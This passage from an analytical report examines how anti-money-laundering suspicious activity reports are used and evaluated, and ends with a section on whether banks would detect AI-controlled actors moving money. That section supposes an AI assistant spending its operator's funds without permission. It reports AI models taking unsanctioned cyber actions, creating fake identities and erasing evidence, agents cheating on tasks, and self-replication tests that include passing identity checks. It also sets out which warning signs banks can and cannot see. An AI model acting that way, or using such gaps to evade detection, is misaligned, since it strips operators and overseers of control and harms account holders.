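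| 437, as in the nominated cases | 1.08 million | 3.8% |

The last row is surely too high, because the nominated cases are exceptional. The middle row is possible but uncertain, because officials said they "may" review more than 100 reports, which isn't an average, and some of those reports would have come from earlier years or turned up in more than one case. Still, one agency with about 2,000 agents could plausibly be reading near 1% of a year's reports.

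In fiscal 2025, five FBI programmes matched their subjects to a total of 20,132 SARs, or one in every 240 that firms filed. The total may count a SAR twice if it names subjects from two programmes. The same programmes' subjects appeared in 18,318 currency transaction reports, about one in 1,200 of those filed.

These numbers are better than the result of Anthony's second calculation. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that reports had prompted all 5,957 FBI arrests of subjects tied to a filing, then divided the arrests by 28.7 million reports to get a success rate of 0.02%. This again divides people by reports, and most of the reports are CTRs. FBI subjects who appeared in any SARs appeared in 2.4 on average. If the people arrested were typical, about 14,400 SARs named them, or 0.3% of a year's SARs.

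A match still doesn't show that the SAR helped. The 0.4% in the table at the start of this section is therefore the share of SARs about people the FBI was interested in within those five programmes. It suggests that most SARs filed in a given year are about people federal investigators are not pursuing at the time.

### Why no agency knows the true rate

To calculate the true share of SARs that lead to enforcement, someone would have to follow all the reports from one year for long enough to find out which ones changed the result of a case. FinCEN has the reports and a record of who searched for them, but the case files are spread across hundreds of agencies and the courts hold the verdicts. FinCEN officials told GAO that they can't connect their search data to case outcomes.

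FinCEN tried to get the missing data for a study of the reports' value, but agencies collected the data inconsistently or not at all. A contractor finished the study in 2020, and in August 2022 FinCEN still had no date for publishing it.

When Congress told the Justice Department to produce yearly statistics, it asked for several things that would help. The department was to say how often a report led to a subpoena or warrant, how much time passed between filing and use, and how many arrests and convictions were related to the reports. Officials gave GAO several reasons why agencies couldn't supply this, besides the difficulty of linking one report to one arrest:

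- No law or regulation defines what it means to "use" a report. Checking a suspect's address might count, or only finding a new suspect.
- The case-tracking systems don't record where each piece of evidence came from, so staff would have to go back through the documents at the end of every case.
- Officials helping with a prosecution generally may not disclose what happens before a grand jury, the secret panel that decides on federal charges, which limits what they can record about the reports.

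They concluded that the cost would be prohibitive with the systems they have. That is a reasonable objection to a complete count, but two agencies had made partial counts. IRS-CI tracked the cases that began with a report. The Secret Service counted the investigations in which it used a report, 313 in 2020 and 275 in 2021. Its officials said they could identify the outcomes of those cases but hadn't routinely done so.

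A random sample may be enough to estimate the share without a complete count. Suppose the Justice Department drew 2,000 SARs at random from 2019 and asked the agencies that had opened each one what happened next. If 20 of them had started a case, the share for all 2019 SARs would probably lie between 0.6% and 1.4%. If none had, it would almost certainly be below 0.2%. Either result would be far better than any estimate available now. Most of the 2,000 would take little work to check, because no investigator would remember them. The sample would still miss uses that nobody recorded.

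Opinion surveys can't show what share of reports leads to enforcement. A FinCEN footnote puts survey response rates below 80%, but the rates GAO found were far lower. Between 8% and 10% of the people FinCEN asked about its search tool in 2018 to 2022 replied, as did only 2% to 3% of those it asked about its analytical reports in 2021 and 2022. FinCEN's contractor offered to check, for an extra fee, whether the people who didn't reply held different views, but FinCEN didn't pay for the check. The 91% of users who found the data valuable in fiscal 2025 may therefore be 91% of the small minority who chose to reply.

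Since the two audits, the Justice Department has surveyed its agencies about what they could record, and its second annual report, covering fiscal 2022, included more statistics. GAO therefore closed both of its 2022 recommendations, although it says only that the department "may be able to" provide more statistics in future. In March 2025 IRS-CI started a programme, CI-FIRST, to tell banks which reports investigators find most useful. FinCEN told GAO in January 2026 that it had redesigned its surveys and asked the contractor to include the missing check for 2025, but FinCEN's review for that year still warns that the check is missing.

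The larger problem is the lack of data on outcomes across the whole government, which has worsened in the United States. The Organized Crime Drug Enforcement Task Forces, a Justice Department office that coordinated investigations by several agencies, kept the closest thing to a shared record. Its staff recorded whether each investigation had used Bank Secrecy Act information, much as British staff tick a box for SARs. In fiscal 2022 its closed investigations produced 684 convictions, 86% of which came from investigations recorded as using such information. As with the British box, a yes did not show whether the information had helped a great deal or very little.

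GAO recommended in 2024 that the Justice Department lead an effort to produce government-wide data on the results of money laundering investigations. The department planned to do this by expanding the task forces' system, and by February 2025 staff were working out how to add other agencies' data. The task forces stopped operating in July 2025, and in September the Attorney General signed a plan that abolished the office and divided some of its functions and resources among the FBI, the department's management division and Homeland Security. GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

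## Whether the number of reports affects results

Since nobody can follow a year's reports through to their outcomes, researchers have asked the cruder question of whether countries that file more SARs later convict more launderers. The three views predict different answers. If banks already report too much, as Takáts feared, extra reports should eventually reduce convictions. If the reports are mainly useful as a searchable record, each extra one should help a little. If the limit is how many reports the authorities can handle, extra reports should change nothing until they hire more people.

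### Reports and convictions in the EU

Jensen and colleagues compared the 28 countries then in the EU, including the UK. They used Europol's figures for SARs filed in each country from 2006 to 2014, and figures for people convicted of money laundering up to 2016 from a European collection of criminal justice statistics. Because laundering cases take years, they compared each year's reports with convictions in each of the next five years, and with the average over the next three and five years.

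The countries differ enormously. The average was 231 reports a year per 100,000 people, but the median was 42 and the highest figure was 2,364. Counting how many convictions go with each extra thousand reports would therefore make little sense, and the researchers used a formula that works in proportions:

*convictions per 100,000 people = A × (reports per 100,000 people)^β*

β describes how the number of convictions changes with the number of reports. If β is 1, twice as many reports are associated with twice as many convictions. If it is 0.5, they are associated with about 41% more. If it is 0, there is no relationship, and if it is negative, more reports are associated with fewer convictions.

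The estimate of β depends heavily on what the model compares. These are the results for average convictions over the following three years, using the simplest version of each model:

| Comparison | β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All countries and years together | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Each country with itself over time | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Each country with itself, after removing changes common to all countries | 0.20 | 0.19 |

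The top row is the least reliable, because anything that makes a country both report more and convict more will look like an effect of reporting. Suppose banks report 10% of launderers and courts convict 5% of all launderers, however many reports are filed. If a country goes from 1,000 launderers to 2,000, reports rise from 100 to 200 and convictions from 50 to 100, even though no report led to a conviction. β was between 0.27 and 0.49 and statistically significant in every version of this model, including ones that control for population, police numbers and the size of the shadow economy.

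Comparing each country with itself over time removes lasting differences between countries, such as how their laws define laundering. The link between reports and convictions is then stronger, with β as high as 0.80, but for convictions four or five years later it falls to about 0.2 and is no longer statistically significant.

But reports and convictions were both rising across Europe in these years. Reports per person grew by almost 240% in the average country between 2006 and 2014. The model in the bottom row therefore tests whether a country whose reports grew faster than its neighbours' also had faster growth in convictions later. In this model, β ranged from −0.29 to 0.20. Only two estimates differed significantly from zero, and both were negative. The link lost significance because the estimates shrank, not because they became less precise.

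Jensen and colleagues suggest that political and regulatory pressure may have led banks to file more reports and prosecutors to take laundering more seriously at the same time. They describe this as speculation, but it is plausible because the same European reforms and international evaluations put pressure on both groups.

The study's estimate is too imprecise to show that extra reports do nothing. An estimate of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.19 gives a 95% range of roughly −0.17 to 0.57. Doubling the reports would go with 11% fewer convictions at the bottom of that range and 48% more at the top. The range is consistent with all three views.

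The control for common changes may also remove too much. If a European reform taught FIUs everywhere to use reports better, the model would treat the improvement as a shared trend and give the reports no credit for it. There are other gaps:

- The researchers had conviction figures for only 179 of a possible 308 country-years, and the countries that don't publish them probably differ from those that do.
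- They counted only money laundering convictions, although reports often lead to cases about other crimes, as in Italy.
- Their measure of investigators is the total number of police officers, which shows little about how many people work on financial crime. The study therefore can't test whether reports help more where the authorities have the staff to use them.
- Nothing in the data measures the quality of the reports.

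In the models that did find a link, β was nearly always below 1, so convictions rose more slowly than reports. Jensen and colleagues consider this broadly consistent with crying wolf. It is equally consistent with a shortage of detectives, since the same number of detectives can't turn twice as many reports into twice as many cases. The study's firmest finding is that the number of reports did not independently predict convictions, which weakens the case for evaluators citing that number as a sign that a country's system works.

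### What happened when Britain asked for fewer requests

The UK came closer to running an experiment when it changed the law to remove one type of report. Officials have to consider every DAML, so to spare them the smallest ones, the law lets a bank make payments below a threshold on a suspect customer's account without asking. Parliament raised the threshold from £250 to £1,000 in January 2023, and then to £3,000 from 31 July 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) (Threshold Amount) (Amendment) Order 2025* (2025). A similar exemption covers firms that close a customer's account and pay out the balance.

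DAMLs peaked at about 105,000 in the year to March 2021, according to The Paypers. The table covers the years since then, using the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* and, for the latest year, figures from the IPA.

| Year to March | DAMLs | Orders that froze, restrained or forfeited assets | Assets denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 83,000 | 1,190 | £306 million |
| 2023 | 74,431 | 1,639 | £273 million |
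| 2024 | 57,081 | 1,785 | £240 million |
| 2025 | 57,666 | 2,048 | £383 million |

(The £306 million is what remains of the agency's three-year total after subtracting the next two years. Financial Institutions News' *NCA publishes SARs report 2020-22* (2023) gives £505.7 million, which can't be right if the agency's total is.)

Requests fell by 45% from their peak while the sum denied to suspected criminals reached a record £382.6 million. Because of the timing, this is much weaker evidence than it seems that needless reports get in the way.

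Almost half of the fall, about 22,000 requests, came before the threshold changed. The best comparison is between the year to March 2023, which had less than three months of the new threshold, and the following year. Requests fell by 23% between those years, although more firms had begun reporting. Assets denied also fell, by 12%, but the threshold is unlikely to be the reason. Nearly all of the drop in the value of refused requests came from requests between £5 million and £10 million, where successful refusals fell from seven to two, and a £1,000 threshold would not have stopped banks from sending requests that large.

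The agency's better evidence is that it refused 1,804 requests in the year to March 2024 where no investigation already existed, up from 1,119. These requests are close to being originating reports. The agency credits better targeting by its own staff and better requests from firms. But the total money denied through these refusals stayed at about £121 million, so the average per refusal fell from £108,000 to £67,000.

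The record total came a year later, when the number of requests rose by 1% and the threshold didn't change. A single request accounted for more than £103 million of that total. The rest came to just under £280 million, 16% more than the year before but less than in 2022, when banks sent 83,000 requests.

Extra staff are a good rival explanation for the 15% rise in orders in the year to March 2025, because they arrived at about the right time. The economic crime levy began in April 2023 and paid for nearly 400 more investigators, analysts and specialists. In 2024-25 it provided £31.5 million for hiring and training, including about 200 new specialists in police and crime agencies and 44 staff at the Crown Prosecution Service, according to Gherson's *The Economic Crime Levy Report 2024–25*. It put another £15.3 million into reforming the SAR system.

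Orders had already risen by 38% in the year to March 2023, before the levy began and mostly before the threshold changed, so those changes can't explain that rise. A more likely cause is the account freezing order, which investigators were using more and more because they can get it faster and with less evidence than older kinds of order. Four annual totals aren't enough to separate the effect of the higher threshold from the effects of more staff and a better legal tool. I think the higher threshold did no visible harm, and the extra staff and freezing orders account for most of the improvement.

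The case for the second rise, to £3,000, rests on figures from a single year rather than on trends. In 2024 firms sent about 23,000 requests for transactions between £1,000 and £3,000, roughly 40% of all DAMLs. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, told MPs that the UKFIU refused 182 of them (Hansard, *Draft Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) (Threshold Amount) (Amendment) Order 2025*, 2025). Those refusals denied criminals £209,565, or 0.1% of the year's total (Parallel Parliament, *Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) (Threshold Amount) (Amendment) Order 2025 Debate*, 2025). The government could therefore stop requiring these requests and lose almost none of the money.

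A small refused payment might still have led investigators to something larger, and the number of reports wouldn't show that. One respondent to the government's consultation also worried that criminals would split payments to stay under the new limit. Ministers promised to monitor this. The figures for the year to March 2026 are the first annual figures to include the £3,000 threshold, which applied for only eight months of that year.

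Neither rise tested whether fewer SARs would be harmless, because a bank that no longer needs a DAML must still file an ordinary SAR if it is suspicious. The total number of SARs hardly moved, from 859,905 in the year to March 2023 to 866,616 two years later. Britain reduced the number of reports that officials have to answer individually and kept the rest in the database. That supports people who want scarce staff to work on the larger cases, without any loss to people who value the database.

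### Cash reports that nobody opens

The best American evidence on unused reports concerns currency transaction reports (CTRs). According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), firms filed more than 167 million CTRs between fiscal 2014 and 2023, and agencies opened about 9 million of them, or 5.4%, in FinCEN's portal. Even among the reports from 2014, agencies had opened only 7.6% by the end of fiscal 2023.

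The portal leaves out the copies that some agencies keep on their own systems. GAO combined both sources for fiscal 2023 and found that agencies accessed about 4 million of the 167 million reports that year, or less than 3%.

Access is a rough measure of use. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any, or read a report's main details on the results screen without leaving a record of access. Agencies accessed 52% of the CTRs that named more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3% of all CTRs, because a report with more names matches more searches. Officials told GAO that these long reports are hard to interpret and tend to produce false matches.

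The 5.4% rate for CTRs is weak evidence about SARs, because firms file CTRs without suspecting anything. Petrol stations appeared in 7.5 million CTRs over the decade, nearly all of them presumably about ordinary takings, and agencies accessed 1.5% of those in fiscal 2023. By FinCEN's figure, at least 60% of SARs are reviewed, more than ten times the CTR rate.

However, many officials told GAO that criminals change their behaviour to avoid CTRs, and that this makes the criminals easier to catch in other ways. Firms recorded more than 900,000 instances of structuring on SARs each year from 2019 to 2023, and agencies accessed such SARs more than 450,000 times a year. The rule requiring CTRs may therefore produce useful SARs even when nobody opens the CTRs themselves.

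GAO still thinks the government could collect far fewer CTRs. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, which would have cut filings by at least 90%. GAO estimated that without CTRs, 90% of agencies could have used SARs instead, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently. Raising the threshold would eliminate many reports on transactions nobody suspected, but it wouldn't show what happens when banks file fewer reports on transactions they do suspect.

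### American rules since October 2025

US policy has mostly followed the defensive filing view.

| Change | Status | View it follows |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 answers on SARs | In effect | Banks file defensively |
| April 2026 programme rule and the Federal Reserve's July version | Proposed | Banks file defensively |
| Higher SAR and CTR thresholds | Senate bill, and under discussion at the Treasury | Banks file too many low-value reports |
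| September 2026 statement on SAR secrecy | In effect, restates existing law | Mostly that banks file defensively |
| September 2026 border order on cash | In effect until March 2027 | The record is worth having |

On 9 October 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators published answers to common questions about SARs. According to Particle News' *Washington moves to pare back low-value BSA reporting with new SAR FAQs*, a bank doesn't have to file merely because a transaction is close to $10,000. It also doesn't have to do a separate review 90 days after a SAR to see whether the activity has continued, or document a decision not to file.

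In the florist's case, the analyst who accepts the story about a property sale could close the alert without writing down her reasons, which makes it less work not to file. But the answers didn't change the SAR rules or the regulators' powers. A bank that keeps no notes will have less to show an examiner who asks about the alert three years later, so a cautious bank may well keep writing them.

FinCEN's proposed rule of 7 April 2026 goes further, because it would limit what examiners may punish. Once a bank has properly set up its anti-laundering programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it, and they would have to consult FinCEN first, according to FinCEN's summary (2026). Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Proposes New Rule* (2026) describes these as "significant or systemic failures". The Federal Reserve didn't join the other banking regulators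 in April, but proposed matching rules for its own banks in July. Both were still proposals in late October 2026.

Under the proposed rule, missing one launderer would no longer be enough to condemn a sound programme. This addresses Takáts's complaint that regulators judge banks with hindsight. In his model, the change amounts to a lower expected fine for an honest mistake.

The danger is that a rule discouraging action over smaller failures could weaken the pressure on banks that file too little. Italian banks reported more after inspections mainly when the supervisor followed up with some kind of action. FinCEN still imposes large penalties for wilful violations. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

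The proposal leaves the dollar thresholds unchanged, and members of Congress objected. In a June letter to FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) said it was "deeply disappointed". The STREAMLINE Act, a Senate bill, would raise the CTR threshold from $10,000 to $30,000 and the SAR thresholds from $2,000 to $3,000 and from $5,000 to $10,000 (ABA Banking Journal, *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*, 2025). American Banker's headline, *Senate Republicans propose raising SAR threshold to $30K*, wrongly applies the CTR figure to SARs. In July 2026 Gacki said that senior Treasury officials might act on the thresholds (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026).

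The September 2026 statement explains what banks may say to a customer without revealing a SAR. A bank may ask where money came from, or say that a hold on her account may relate to suspected fraud. The florist could then show the sale contract, and the bank wouldn't need to file. If she couldn't explain the money, the SAR would at least record what she said. Similar guidance might help British compliance staff who misunderstand the tipping-off offence.

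On the day regulators issued that statement, FinCEN also renewed an order that makes money transmitters and similar firms near the Mexican border file CTRs for cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. In Texas and New Mexico the order now covers only particular zip codes instead of whole counties, but it still requires reports on people nobody suspects. The next day FinCEN published an analysis of 33,904 reports that linked $12.7 billion in suspicious activity to online investment scams. Analysts can find a pattern like that only if many banks have filed reports.

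Other changes reduce the information that the government and banks collect. In August FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to it. In November it dropped a 2020 plan to collect details of smaller cross-border payments, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. It also proposed no longer requiring banks to identify a company's owners each time the company opens another account, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). None of the American changes provides more investigators, which the British levy pays for and which would be needed if the bottleneck view is right.

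### Software that sorts alerts

Banks could also cut the work by letting software decide which alerts an analyst sees. In *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graph Features* (2021), Eddin, Bono and colleagues tested this on a real bank's data. A machine learning model scored each alert that the bank's ordinary rules raised, using information about the customer and connected accounts. The model removed 80% of the false alerts and kept more than 90% of the true ones.

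At the hypothetical bank with 100,000 accounts, the rules raised 2,088 alerts, 90 of them about launderers. A model this good would leave about 400 false alerts and 81 true ones. Analysts would have 77% fewer alerts to read, but 83% of the remaining alerts would still be false, and the bank would miss nine launderers its rules had flagged.

Tests of this kind generally count an alert as "true" if an analyst turned it into a report, because banks seldom learn what happened after they filed. The software therefore learns to imitate the bank's past filing, including any reports filed defensively. Better feedback from investigators would improve both the software and the analysts' decisions.

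A model that only sorts alerts can't find anything the rules missed. Some newer systems replace the rules. Google, which sells one, said in 2023 that HSBC had found two to four times as much suspicious activity with it while alerts fell by 60%. If other banks get similar results, they will review fewer alerts but file more SARs, which will give the FIU more work.

French Hill and Warren Davidson asked FinCEN in a House letter to let firms use AI throughout their anti-laundering programmes, according to Orrick (2026).

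### Reports that software drafts

Language models can also write the reports, and in Takáts's model this could increase over-reporting without any change in the law. In the earlier example, with a fine of $100,000, the bank filed only on strong suspicions, because a report cost $200 and not reporting a weak suspicion cost an expected $50 in fines. If software cuts the cost of a report to $40, the bank will file on weak suspicions too. It will then send in 2,000 reports instead of 1,000, leaving investigators as badly off as they were when the fine was $1 million.

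Real savings will probably be smaller, because much of the cost comes from investigating the customer. The October 2025 answers also make it cheaper to close an alert, which could reduce filings. American SAR filings rose by about 2% in fiscal 2025, but the totals don't show how many reports software helped to write, so we can't tell whether it contributed to the rise.

Drafting software could also improve the reports. In seconds, a model can turn an analyst's notes into the kind of narrative that Horton, the IRS official, wanted. But it can do the same when the bank is barely suspicious. Investigators can now take a thin narrative as a hint that nobody at the bank was very worried, and they would lose that hint if every SAR were equally well written.

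The extra reports would matter most to the people who follow up leads, who would have more to choose from but no more time to pursue them. Takáts's fee would cost little to apply here. In the example, charging $20 a report would raise the bank's cost of reporting to $60, more than the $50 it risks by not reporting a weak suspicion, so it would go back to reporting only the strong ones.

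## Whether a bank would report money moved by an AI-controlled actor

An AI-controlled actor would need money, if only to pay for the computers it runs on. Most ways of holding or spending money involve a bank, a payment company or a cryptocurrency exchange, all of which file SARs. Whether one of them would report an AI depends mainly on where the AI got its money and its account. The legal tests for reporting concern criminal money and, in the US, conduct that doesn't fit the customer. A transaction isn't suspicious under any of these tests just because software decided to make it. Bank customers use AI too, and some AI systems can now make payments themselves.

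An AI might spend from the account of its operator (the person or company that runs it) against the operator's wishes, use accounts in other people's names, or earn money honestly and spend it lawfully.

### An AI that spends its operator's money

Suppose the Ohio florist gives an AI assistant access to her business account so that it can pay her growers. It does, but it also starts sending $1,500 a week to a cloud computing company for work she never asked for. After four weeks these payments total $6,000, which is over the US reporting minimum because related payments are counted together.

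Her money comes from selling flowers, so the bank has no reason to think it is criminal, and nobody is trying to avoid a CTR. That leaves the third US ground, which covers payments that are unusual for the customer and that the bank can't explain. Her profile lists growers, a landlord and two employees, but no computing company. However, many small shops pay for online software, so an analyst who got an alert about these payments would probably accept that explanation and close the alert.

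A UK bank would find a report harder to justify, because it must suspect that the money is somebody's benefit from a crime. The florist gave the assistant access, and the law doesn't treat an AI as a person who can steal, so there may have been no crime. The EU test raises the same difficulty. In practice, a bank that noticed the payments might suspect a human hacker and file a SAR. That suspicion could be valid even though no human hacker was involved.

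The florist is more likely to notice than her bank. Once she complains, the bank knows that its own customer can't explain the payments, which is a much better reason to file. It may not look into them very hard, though, because a bank has less reason to investigate if it owes no refund. The American Banker opinion article *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* points out that under US consumer payment and credit rules, a bank may not be liable for losses that a customer's authorised agent causes. The florist has a business account, so she would depend on her contract with the bank instead.

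If an AI developer already pays cloud companies millions of dollars a month, a few thousand more won't look odd to its bank. The developer's own accountants are more likely to catch the extra spending, but they may miss it too. The risk is plausible. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in 2026 that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, according to a summary by the podcaster Robert Wiblin.

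### Accounts in other people's names

An AI has no legal identity, so it can't open a bank account in its own name. It might use a stolen or invented identity, or an account lent by a person. Banks have the strongest grounds for reporting in this situation, even if they don't realize an AI is involved, because lying about who controls an account is usually a crime. In the US, the account would fall under the first ground if the money came from crime, and under the third if the bank couldn't explain who was behind it. In the UK, a false identity suggests fraud, which can easily lead a bank to suspect that the money in the account is the proceeds of that fraud.

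Banks already report accounts that they suspect were opened with AI-made identities. In an alert on deepfakes, FinCEN (2024) described a rise since 2023 in SARs about suspected AI-made images, videos and documents. Criminals had opened accounts with identities probably made with generative AI, then used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds. Banks often missed the fakes when the accounts were opened and found them only when they reviewed the documents again. In some cases they did so because of other activity on the account, such as money that left as soon as it arrived.

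The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) includes the possibility of fully automated laundering by AI agents, "with minimal human oversight", in its *Horizon Scan* (2025). In one scenario, agents move millions of dollars a month through hundreds of accounts that belong to recruited people. FATF says that several of its scenarios come from real cases, but it doesn't say which. All four scenarios assume that a human criminal sets the AI to work, but a bank would file the same SARs on 200 linked accounts whether a person or an AI was in charge.

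### An AI that earns money lawfully

Suppose a man registers a company, connects an AI system to its bank account and then takes no further part. The AI designs websites for small businesses, takes in about $20,000 a month and spends most of it on computing. The company pays its taxes, and the bank knows the owner's name and what the company sells.

None of the US grounds for filing applies, because the money is lawful, nobody is avoiding a currency transaction report, and the payments fit the account's profile. The account doesn't meet the UK or EU test either. A bank that files nothing has followed the law, and better monitoring software wouldn't change that. If governments want to know about such accounts, they will need a different rule, such as a duty to tell the bank that software controls the account.

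The company's ownership might still give the bank a reason for suspicion. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI agents that buy and sell, points out that identity checks and anti-laundering rules assume a human account holder. If the bank discovered that the registered owner had died or had never existed, it would have something to report. But banks check ownership mainly when a company opens an account.

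### What AI systems have managed so far

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured some of the skills that an AI-controlled actor would need. It studies self-replication, in which a model copies itself to new computers without anyone asking it to. AISI breaks this into four abilities:

- getting hold of its own weights, the numbers that make up the model
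- obtaining money or computing power
- copying itself onto new machines
- continuing to run there

Its tasks include passing the identity checks that guard financial services and buying computing from a cloud company.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 such evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing, the part a bank might notice, and struggled to copy themselves and stay in place.

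In December 2025, AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, because its tasks are simplified and a real attempt would need several steps in a row without anyone noticing. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt takes five steps. A model that succeeds at each step 60% of the time would complete all five about 8% of the time, and one that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would complete all five about 59% of the time. A moderate improvement at each step could therefore make an unlikely result a likely one. Models have improved a great deal since AISI made its judgement, so it offers little reassurance now.

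In 2026, AISI was testing AI models' hacking skills when it found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 "unsanctioned" actions without being told to, including attacks on real people and organisations, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI knew of no real-world harm. According to the newspaper Eastern Eye, most of the incidents involved Mythos and two involved Sol, and the models created fake online identities and tried to erase evidence.

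Setting up a fake profile on a website is much easier than opening a bank account under a false name, so the incident is better evidence of what a model might try than of whether it would get past a bank. Together with the results on identity checks, however, the incident makes accounts in false names a realistic concern.

### What a bank can and cannot see

A bank knows the amount, time and recipient of each payment. For each login it usually knows the device and the rough location, and it may also record how the user moves through the site. The deepfake alert lists nine red flags, plus other signs that should make a bank look more closely at an account. The table groups the main ones by what the bank has to check and adds examples of innocent explanations that FinCEN doesn't list.

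| What the bank checks | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Photo | It matches an online gallery of AI-made faces | Few, unless the match is wrong |
| Written answers | Software identifies the text as AI-written | The customer used a chatbot to write them |
| Device and location | They don't fit the identity documents | Travel, or a lawful agent running elsewhere |
| Timing | Rapid transactions on a new account | A new business |
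| Recipients | Large payments to gambling sites or crypto exchanges | The customer gambles or trades |
| Similar accounts | They appear to act together | A family, or companies with one owner |

FinCEN warns that no single flag is enough and that banks should consider the surrounding facts. Most of the flags concern false identities or stolen money, so they would help a bank find an AI that used other people's names. They would do little to expose the florist's assistant or the website company, because both accounts belong to real customers with genuine documents.

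Payment data can't prove a crime by itself. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (Li, Ranbaduge and Ng, 2024) lists three oddities that such data can show: money of unexplained origin, rapid movement through several channels, and activity that doesn't fit the customer. None of these is illegal, and investigators have to connect them to an underlying crime such as tax evasion or drug trafficking. The payments of an AI that moved its earnings around could show all three without any such crime, and an analyst who found none might reasonably close the alert.

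The bank also can't see who decided to make a payment. Suppose it receives an order to pay $900 from the florist's account to the cloud company. The florist may have placed the order herself, or the assistant may have placed it, either following her instructions or ignoring them. The order looks the same in all three cases because it doesn't include what she told the assistant.

Login data doesn't settle the question if the assistant signs in with her password. Speakers from the US bank Truist and the technology company Cognizant raised this problem at a conference in June 2026, saying that banks had designed their fraud and identity controls for people rather than for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

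### When lawful agents also pay for things

Software acting as the customer is becoming common. Banco Santander has made what it called Europe's first live payment by an AI agent from start to finish. By July 2026 Visa was announcing live purchases by agents across Europe, with more than 30 card-issuing banks taking part, according to Callsign's *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it*. Callsign sells fraud detection to banks, so it benefits if they worry about agent payments, but the purchases were publicly announced.

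Tools for such agents have also spread. AISI examined more than 1,000 public connectors that let AI systems use outside financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new ones let an AI carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, rather than only read data. AISI relied on the publishers' descriptions and didn't check that the connectors worked as described.

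Machine-like behaviour used to be a useful warning sign. Banks could spot an ordinary bot by its timing, the way it moved through a website and the fact that it wasn't on the customer's device. Digital Transactions (2026), a payments trade magazine, quotes an industry executive named Faulkner as saying that the banks his firm works with "cannot reliably distinguish" a customer from that customer's AI agent. Transmit Security, which also sells security software, argues in *Blinded by the AI Agent* (2025) that agents look nothing like people even when their activity is legitimate, and that the device no longer identifies the customer because agents run on cloud computers.

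These accounts may both be right, because an agent on a remote server may look very odd while one in the customer's own browser doesn't. An agent that looks like the customer raises no alert, and one that looks odd may still be working for an honest customer.

The spread of AI agents also affects the legal test, because the third US ground depends on what is normal for a particular customer. If the florist's AI assistant has paid her growers at 3 a.m. from a distant data centre for six months, such payments are now normal for her, and the bank would be right to ignore them. As more customers use agents this way, a rule that flags every such payment would produce far more alerts than analysts could handle, and the bank would relax it for everyone.

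A bank could regain some of its ability to spot unusual payments by asking customers whether they use an AI agent and what for. If the florist's profile recorded that her agent only pays growers, its payments to a computing company would stand out much more than they do now.

### Identifying the agent

If banks could tell agents from people, they could monitor the two differently. The American Banker opinion article suggests that anti-laundering rules might require banks to link every agent to a verified customer. Banks already have to identify their customers, and this would extend that duty to the software customers use. Many banks haven't yet settled simpler questions, such as whether an agent may search for rates on their websites or fill in a customer's application, according to American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*.

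Technology and payment companies are developing standards of their own. Mao and colleagues compare several:

| Standard | What it does | Status in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | Lets programs on the Ethereum blockchain check an agent's identity, limit its spending, cancel its authority and treat its payments differently from a person's | Draft, with limited use |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Has agents describe the payment they want in a form that other software can read | No widely adopted version |
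| Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo | Standardises how software pays for online services | In live use, and the most mature |

See and Tan (2026) argue in *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* that the legal checks must become faster too, because slow, manual checks would take away most of the speed advantage of payments by agents. (Stablecoins are digital tokens that hold a steady value, usually a dollar each.) Automatic checks could stop a payment to a known criminal before it goes through, but like monitoring, they can only test for things that somebody has defined as wrong.

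Identification alone wouldn't have helped the florist, because the assistant really was hers. A spending limit or a list of approved recipients would have. Identification also wouldn't expose an agent linked to a false customer, because the bank would have verified the wrong person. The main benefit would come if nearly all lawful agents identified themselves, because automated activity without an identity would then look suspicious again. So few do now that a missing identity means very little.

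### An invented example with 10 million accounts

Suppose a bank has 10 million accounts, and AI-controlled actors run 100 of them. Its monitoring software raises alerts on 1% of ordinary accounts and 30% of AI-controlled ones. Analysts file SARs on 5% of the alerts from ordinary accounts and 20% of those from AI-controlled accounts. These numbers are invented, and no one knows the true ones.

| | Ordinary accounts | AI-controlled accounts |
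|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 9,999,900 | 100 |
| Alerts | 99,999 | 30 |
| SARs | about 5,000 | 6 |

The bank reports only six of the 100 AI-controlled accounts, even though each is about 120 times as likely as an ordinary account to end up in a SAR. About one in 830 of the bank's SARs concerns an AI-controlled account.

None of the six needs to mention AI. An analyst would describe what she found, such as a doubtful passport, money that arrived and left within a day, or a customer who didn't answer questions. FinCEN asks banks to include a search term in SARs about deepfakes, but an analyst would add it only if she had spotted a deepfake.

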